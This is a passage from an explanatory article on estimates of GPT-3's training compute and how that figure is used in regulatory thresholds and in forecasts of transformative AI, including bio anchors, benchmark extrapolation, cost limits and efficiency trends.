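Some later entries are as reliable as GPT-3's. Meta published details of Llama 3.1-405B, so Epoch can calculate its training compute from the parameters and the data, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But OpenAI didn't publish such details for GPT-4. Epoch's estimate relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the training time, and *Estimation* uses it as the example of a "Speculative" entry. Taken literally, that label's margin of a factor of 31 either way means that GPT-4 took about 2 to 2,000 times as much compute as GPT-3.

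The real uncertainty is probably much smaller, and figures from the start-up Inflection allow a rough check. Inflection reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for its model Inflection-2 and later wrote that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the older and weaker Inflection-2. If Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This minimum is a fifth above Epoch's estimate, which is close for an estimate of this kind.

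For some models, Epoch has had to estimate training compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses them to find the compute that matches another model's scores. When Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, the estimate was 4.6 times the true value. The method tends to overestimate compute for models with better training techniques, because they score higher with the same amount of compute.

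Anthropic has now given some evidence of this kind of error. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post of 4 December, Kaplan (2026) states that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, also led the 2020 paper with the 6ND rule. The limit of 10^26 FLOP is 318 times GPT-3's total. If the largest runs had kept growing at 4.7 times a year after Grok 3, they would have reached about 7 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, some 70 times Kaplan's limit.

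Kaplan's statement doesn't show that the largest runs have stopped growing. "Most" allows for exceptions, which could well be Anthropic's biggest models. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter who estimates the size of training runs, makes this point in a thread begun by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, and suggests Mythos and Fable as candidates. Kaplan's post also doesn't cover other companies' totals. It does make it risky to infer a model's compute from its capabilities. Epoch's estimate for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, based largely on its presumed size relative to other models. Kaplan's statement covers only 2026, so it doesn't refute this estimate, but it makes the lower part of Epoch's range, which begins at 5 × 10^25, look more likely.

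Nesov's correction shows how imprecise such estimates are. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series. He now thinks Anthropic used half as much chip capacity as he had assumed and trained with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which halves the operations a chip performs per second. Together the two changes cut his estimate to a quarter. Epoch counts an operation as one FLOP whatever the number format, so a wrong guess about the format alone can put a hardware-based estimate off by a factor of two.

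Compute spent after pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) also complicates these estimates. GPT-3 had no later stage, so 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP covers all of its training. Newer models go through a long stage of reinforcement learning, and Epoch's list gives no totals for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, partly because their scores may relate to compute differently. Figures from Kaplan's post, reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), suggest how much this stage can improve a model. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss after pretraining, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127. Counting only pretraining operations would miss whatever compute produced that gain.

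Epoch records pretraining compute and keeps fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) in a separate column. Kaplan's limit of 10^26 seems to cover all training, because according to backslashN, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, has confirmed that it includes reinforcement learning. If so, the pretraining totals of those Claude models are lower still.

### Compute thresholds

Epoch calls a model "large-scale" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, and GPT-3 took about three times that. Rahman and colleagues count two such models in 2020, Meena and GPT-3, and more than 40 in 2023 alone. (Their report's summary gives 11 for 2020, which doesn't match the body text.) The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use the same threshold. They treat training compute above it, together with the ability to generate text, speech, images or video, as a sign that a model counts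 as "general-purpose" under the EU's AI Act, and a model like GPT-3 would meet that test.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, about 32 times GPT-3's total. The Act counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so a developer can't simply compare Epoch's figure with the threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch's list had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be.

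California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as 机器之心 notes, and according to Kaplan most of the Claude models of 2026 fall below it. Since June 2026 Anthropic has been asking for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues thought thresholds might instead have to rise over time, because more and more models would cross them.

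## The figure as a starting point for AI forecasts

GPT-3's total is also a starting point for forecasts of more capable AI. Training GPT-3 took a known amount of compute and produced a model with known abilities. A forecaster estimates how much compute some greater ability would need, and then divides the gap by a growth rate:

years = log(compute needed / 3.14 × 10^23) / log(growth per year)

If an ability needs a million times GPT-3's compute, reaching it would take six years if compute grows tenfold a year, or nearly 13 if it grows threefold. Forecasters usually include algorithmic efficiency in the growth rate, because halving the compute a method needs has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. They call compute adjusted in this way "effective compute".

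### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows the answer, so Cotra weighted six guesses drawn from biology. The last column of the table compares her medians with GPT-3's total training compute.

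| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 4.5 |
| Brain-like network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 7.5 |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 10 |
| Brain-like network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 11 |
| Brain-like network, feedback over months or years | 10^38 | 15% | 14.5 |
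| Evolution: all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 17.5 |

She gives the remaining 10% to the possibility that even evolution's total is too low. Added from the top row down, the weights reach 50% in the middle of the fourth row, so her overall median is somewhere near 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about 100 billion times GPT-3's total.

The three "brain-like network" rows differ in what Cotra calls the effective horizon length. This is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. For GPT-3 it is a single token. For a model that has to learn how to run a research project, it could be months. Her formula multiplies the model's computation per second of experience by the horizon length and by the number of data points, which grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8. For the fourth row, her central values are 10^16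 FLOP per second, a horizon of about 32,000 seconds (8.8 hours) and 3 × 10^14 parameters:

10^16 × 32,000 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP

Her simulation draws each input from a wide range, and its median is lower, at 3 × 10^34.

GPT-3's compute plays almost no part in this. The report instead compares compute requirements with AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft and took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra rules out any requirement below AlphaStar's total and gives less probability to requirements up to 10^27 FLOP, because if that much compute were enough, some company would probably have trained such a profitable model already. The report uses GPT-3 as evidence about data. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet it was much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language.

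Later writers started the calculation with GPT-3 instead of AlphaStar. One example is *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten. This changes little, because GPT-3's training compute is only three times AlphaStar's.

According to Epoch AI's summary, the report assumes that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, efficiency doubles every two to three years, and spending doubles every two years after 2025. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year. At that rate, growing 11 orders of magnitude from GPT-3 takes 28 years, until 2048. The full model, which has faster growth before 2025 and limits on each trend, gives even odds by 2052.

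By the same division, the date depends much more on the choice of row than on GPT-3's total. If the total were twice as high, the date would move by nine months, while going from the fourth row to the second or the fifth moves it by nine years.

### The comparison with the brain

Forecasters also use the figure more directly, by comparing it with the computation in a human brain. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the relevant neuroscience for Open Philanthropy. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), an essay by the researcher Daniel Dewey, takes its range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, from that review. Cotra uses 10^15 FLOP/s.

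| Brain's speed | Brain time equal to GPT-3's training | GPT-3's total in 32-year lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 1,000 years | 31 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10 years | 0.3 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 36 days | 0.003 |

If the low estimate of the compute in a human lifetime is right, GPT-3 was trained with 31 lifetimes' worth and still couldn't do most people's jobs, so it must have lacked something other than compute. If the high estimate is right, it had a third of a percent of one lifetime, and its failings are to be expected. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, while the largest possible omission from GPT-3's own training run is a third, so a more accurate figure for GPT-3 would not settle whether compute was what it lacked.

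Even assuming the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, the two totals come from very different kinds of learning. GPT-3's training used as much computation as a brain performs in ten years, but it processed as much text as a person would read in 3,000 years, so it used about 300 times less computation per token than a human reader would.

Cotra also adjusts the comparison. A human lifetime at 10^15 FLOP/s comes to 10^24 FLOP. She multiplies this by 1,000, partly because models like GPT-3 need much more data than people do and babies may be born with useful knowledge from evolution. Excluding amounts of compute that companies could already afford raises the median to 10^28 FLOP.

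### From compute to test scores

Forecasters can also estimate the requirement from GPT-3's own test results. Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) used the scores of all eight GPT-3 models on benchmarks in 11 categories, from translation to arithmetic. All eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed, so simply extending a graph of score against size would understate the benefit of size.

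Finnveden instead plotted the scores against the models' loss in predicting text, then used a scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues to calculate the parameters and tokens needed for any lower loss, and 6ND to convert these into FLOP. This method assumes that two models with the same loss do equally well on the tests, whatever their size.

He estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to 1 million times GPT-3's compute would be enough, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better software might cut that about tenfold, after allowing for a shortage of data. He expected that a model this good could do much of the work of a call centre or a personal assistant, but probably not most of the work in the economy.

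Finnveden calls the longer extrapolations quite shaky, with reason. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat for the smaller models and then rose sharply, and a smooth average across categories hides such jumps. He also noticed that scores would become near-perfect at about Cotra's median parameter count, and took this as some evidence for her estimate. This evidence is weak because it assumes that doing well on these tests is a good proxy for matching people at short tasks, which he was unsure of.

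### When growth becomes unaffordable

Forecasters can also work in the other direction, from a growth rate to the point where nobody can pay for it. Lohn and Musser (2022) did this in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), using OpenAI's trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months. They priced a petaflop/s-day at about $450 on Google's chips. At that price, GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days would cost $1.65 million, but they assume the chips run at full speed and say that Lambda's estimate of $4.6 million is probably more accurate.

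The trend line was at about 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day of GPT-3's release, so GPT-3 was already below it. By the end of 2021 the line reached a million petaflop/s-days, which would have cost over $450 million. On the same trend, a single training run would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and more than US annual GDP by June 2026. If the amount of compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the trend would pass US GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027. Chip supply would also be a limit, because by the end of 2025 training one model would have required every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

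Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might have broken already. They were right. GPT-4 came out 15 months after the end of 2021 and, by Epoch's estimate, used about a quarter of the compute that the trend implied for that date.

Their forecast for GPT-4 itself was good too. They assumed that it would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch estimates that it took 2.1 × 10^25. Their expectation that progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute was less accurate. Growth in compute slowed, but Grok 3's training run still used almost 1,500 times as much as GPT-3's.

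### Equal compute, unequal ability

Two models trained with the same total compute can have very different abilities, so compute is an imperfect stand-in for ability in all these forecasts. GPT-3 is a good example because it trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had found that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. Dewey calculated that their scaling law gives about 127 billion parameters for GPT-3's training compute, fairly close to the actual 175 billion.

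In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, the 6ND rule becomes 120 × N², and GPT-3's compute gives

N = √(3.14 × 10^23 / 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters

trained on about 1 trillion tokens. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' choice to leave out the embeddings, which matters most in small models like the ones they studied. When Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and counted all the parameters, the best size grew as compute to the power of 0.49, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' result. When they left out the embeddings, the power was 0.74, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73.

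Cottier used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss to estimate how much compute it would take to match GPT-3 with a better split between parameters and training tokens. He got 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the original, for a model of 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens. That is 78 tokens per parameter, which doesn't fit the rule of 20. The formula's published constants seem to be the reason. A later re-analysis corrected them, and Pearce and Song list both versions. With the corrected constants, Cottier's method gives 41 billion parameters, 780 billion tokens (19 per parameter) and 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a saving of about 40% instead of two-thirds.

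Forecasters deal with the objection by assuming that efficiency improves each year, but estimates of the rate vary a lot. Cotra relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match the image classifier AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because nobody can directly optimise the training of a transformative model before one exists. The table starts with a task that needs as much compute as GPT-3 and shows how much it would need three years later at each rate.

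| Source of the rate | Gain per year | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 times | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7 times | 6.4 × 10^22 |
| Epoch's data, as the Astral Codex Ten review reports them | 3 times | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 6 times | 1.5 × 10^21 |

The last rate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, cuts the requirement by a factor of 216 over three years, to 17 petaflop/s-days. That is enough compute to train an 800-million-parameter model on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens.

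A model this small may not have been able to match GPT-3 by 2023. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, progress on hard tasks, where many improvements are still to be found, can be ten times as fast as on easy ones, so a rate for the best recent models may not apply to a task at GPT-3's level. Some improvements also help large models more. The two rules for splitting compute between parameters and tokens differ more as budgets grow, so a small model gains little from switching rules. *GATE* (2025), Epoch's model of AI's effects on the economy, uses effective compute to predict which tasks AI can do. Epoch lists as a limitation that a single efficiency factor can't show gains that differ with scale.

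The rate may not be steady either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's record of its base models' loss, which measures how poorly they predict text. It calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is a reason not to apply one yearly rate to the whole period since GPT-3, although it isn't a measurement of efficiency, because loss falls with more compute as well as with better methods.

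### How the forecasts have fared

Cotra's date of around 2050 now looks much too late. She revised it two years later in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), giving a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She cited surprisingly fast progress, a lower bar for what counts as transformative, and the chance that training with quick feedback would be enough. Dewey added a note to his essay in mid-2022 saying that it already felt out of date, and Finnveden redrew his graph with new scaling laws and larger models.

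The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went much further. It gives a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone differs from Cotra's, and the forecast is based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research, not on a gap in compute.

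Cotra's error came mostly from underestimating gains in efficiency rather than growth in compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions with Epoch's data in a report card by John Crox and finds her close on both spending and prices. But effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while she had expected 3.6. (Her 3.6 must refer to the early years, since her later rates multiply to only 2.5.) Efficiency improved threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold she had assumed. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of 150, while her underestimate of compute growth compounds to about 5.

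At 10.7 times a year, the 11 orders of magnitude take less than 11 years, and the date becomes early 2031. Crox got 2030 by putting the same data into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model. The threefold figure for efficiency gains may even be too low. Kaplan has said that public estimates of recent models' compute are too high. If so, those models needed less compute than estimated, and efficiency improved faster than the estimates imply.

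Efficiency gains also explain why Finnveden's cost estimates now look high. He would not have been surprised by gains of one or two orders of magnitude in five years, but a threefold gain each year compounds to 2.4 orders of magnitude over that period, and a sixfold gain to 3.9.

The amount of compute needed for transformative AI is harder to check. Cotra's horizon is how soon feedback arrives in training, not how long a task the trained model can do, and she expected some skills learned over short horizons to carry over to longer ones. The Astral Codex Ten review treats the anchor with feedback in seconds as ruled out, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But those models first learned by predicting one token at a time, so their ability to do hours of work if anything favours the lower anchors.

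A rough calculation supports this. Kaplan's limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of the 2026 Claude models is equivalent to 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods if efficiency improved threefold a year, or 10^31 if it improved sixfold. One more year of growth at recent rates would raise this to between 10^30 and 2 × 10^32. If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, Cotra's median of 3 × 10^34 will have been two to four orders of magnitude too high, or somewhat less if the largest runs are well above Kaplan's limit. The AI Futures Project's forecast could also come true without Cotra's median being too high, if AI systems that do research raise efficiency much faster than people have.
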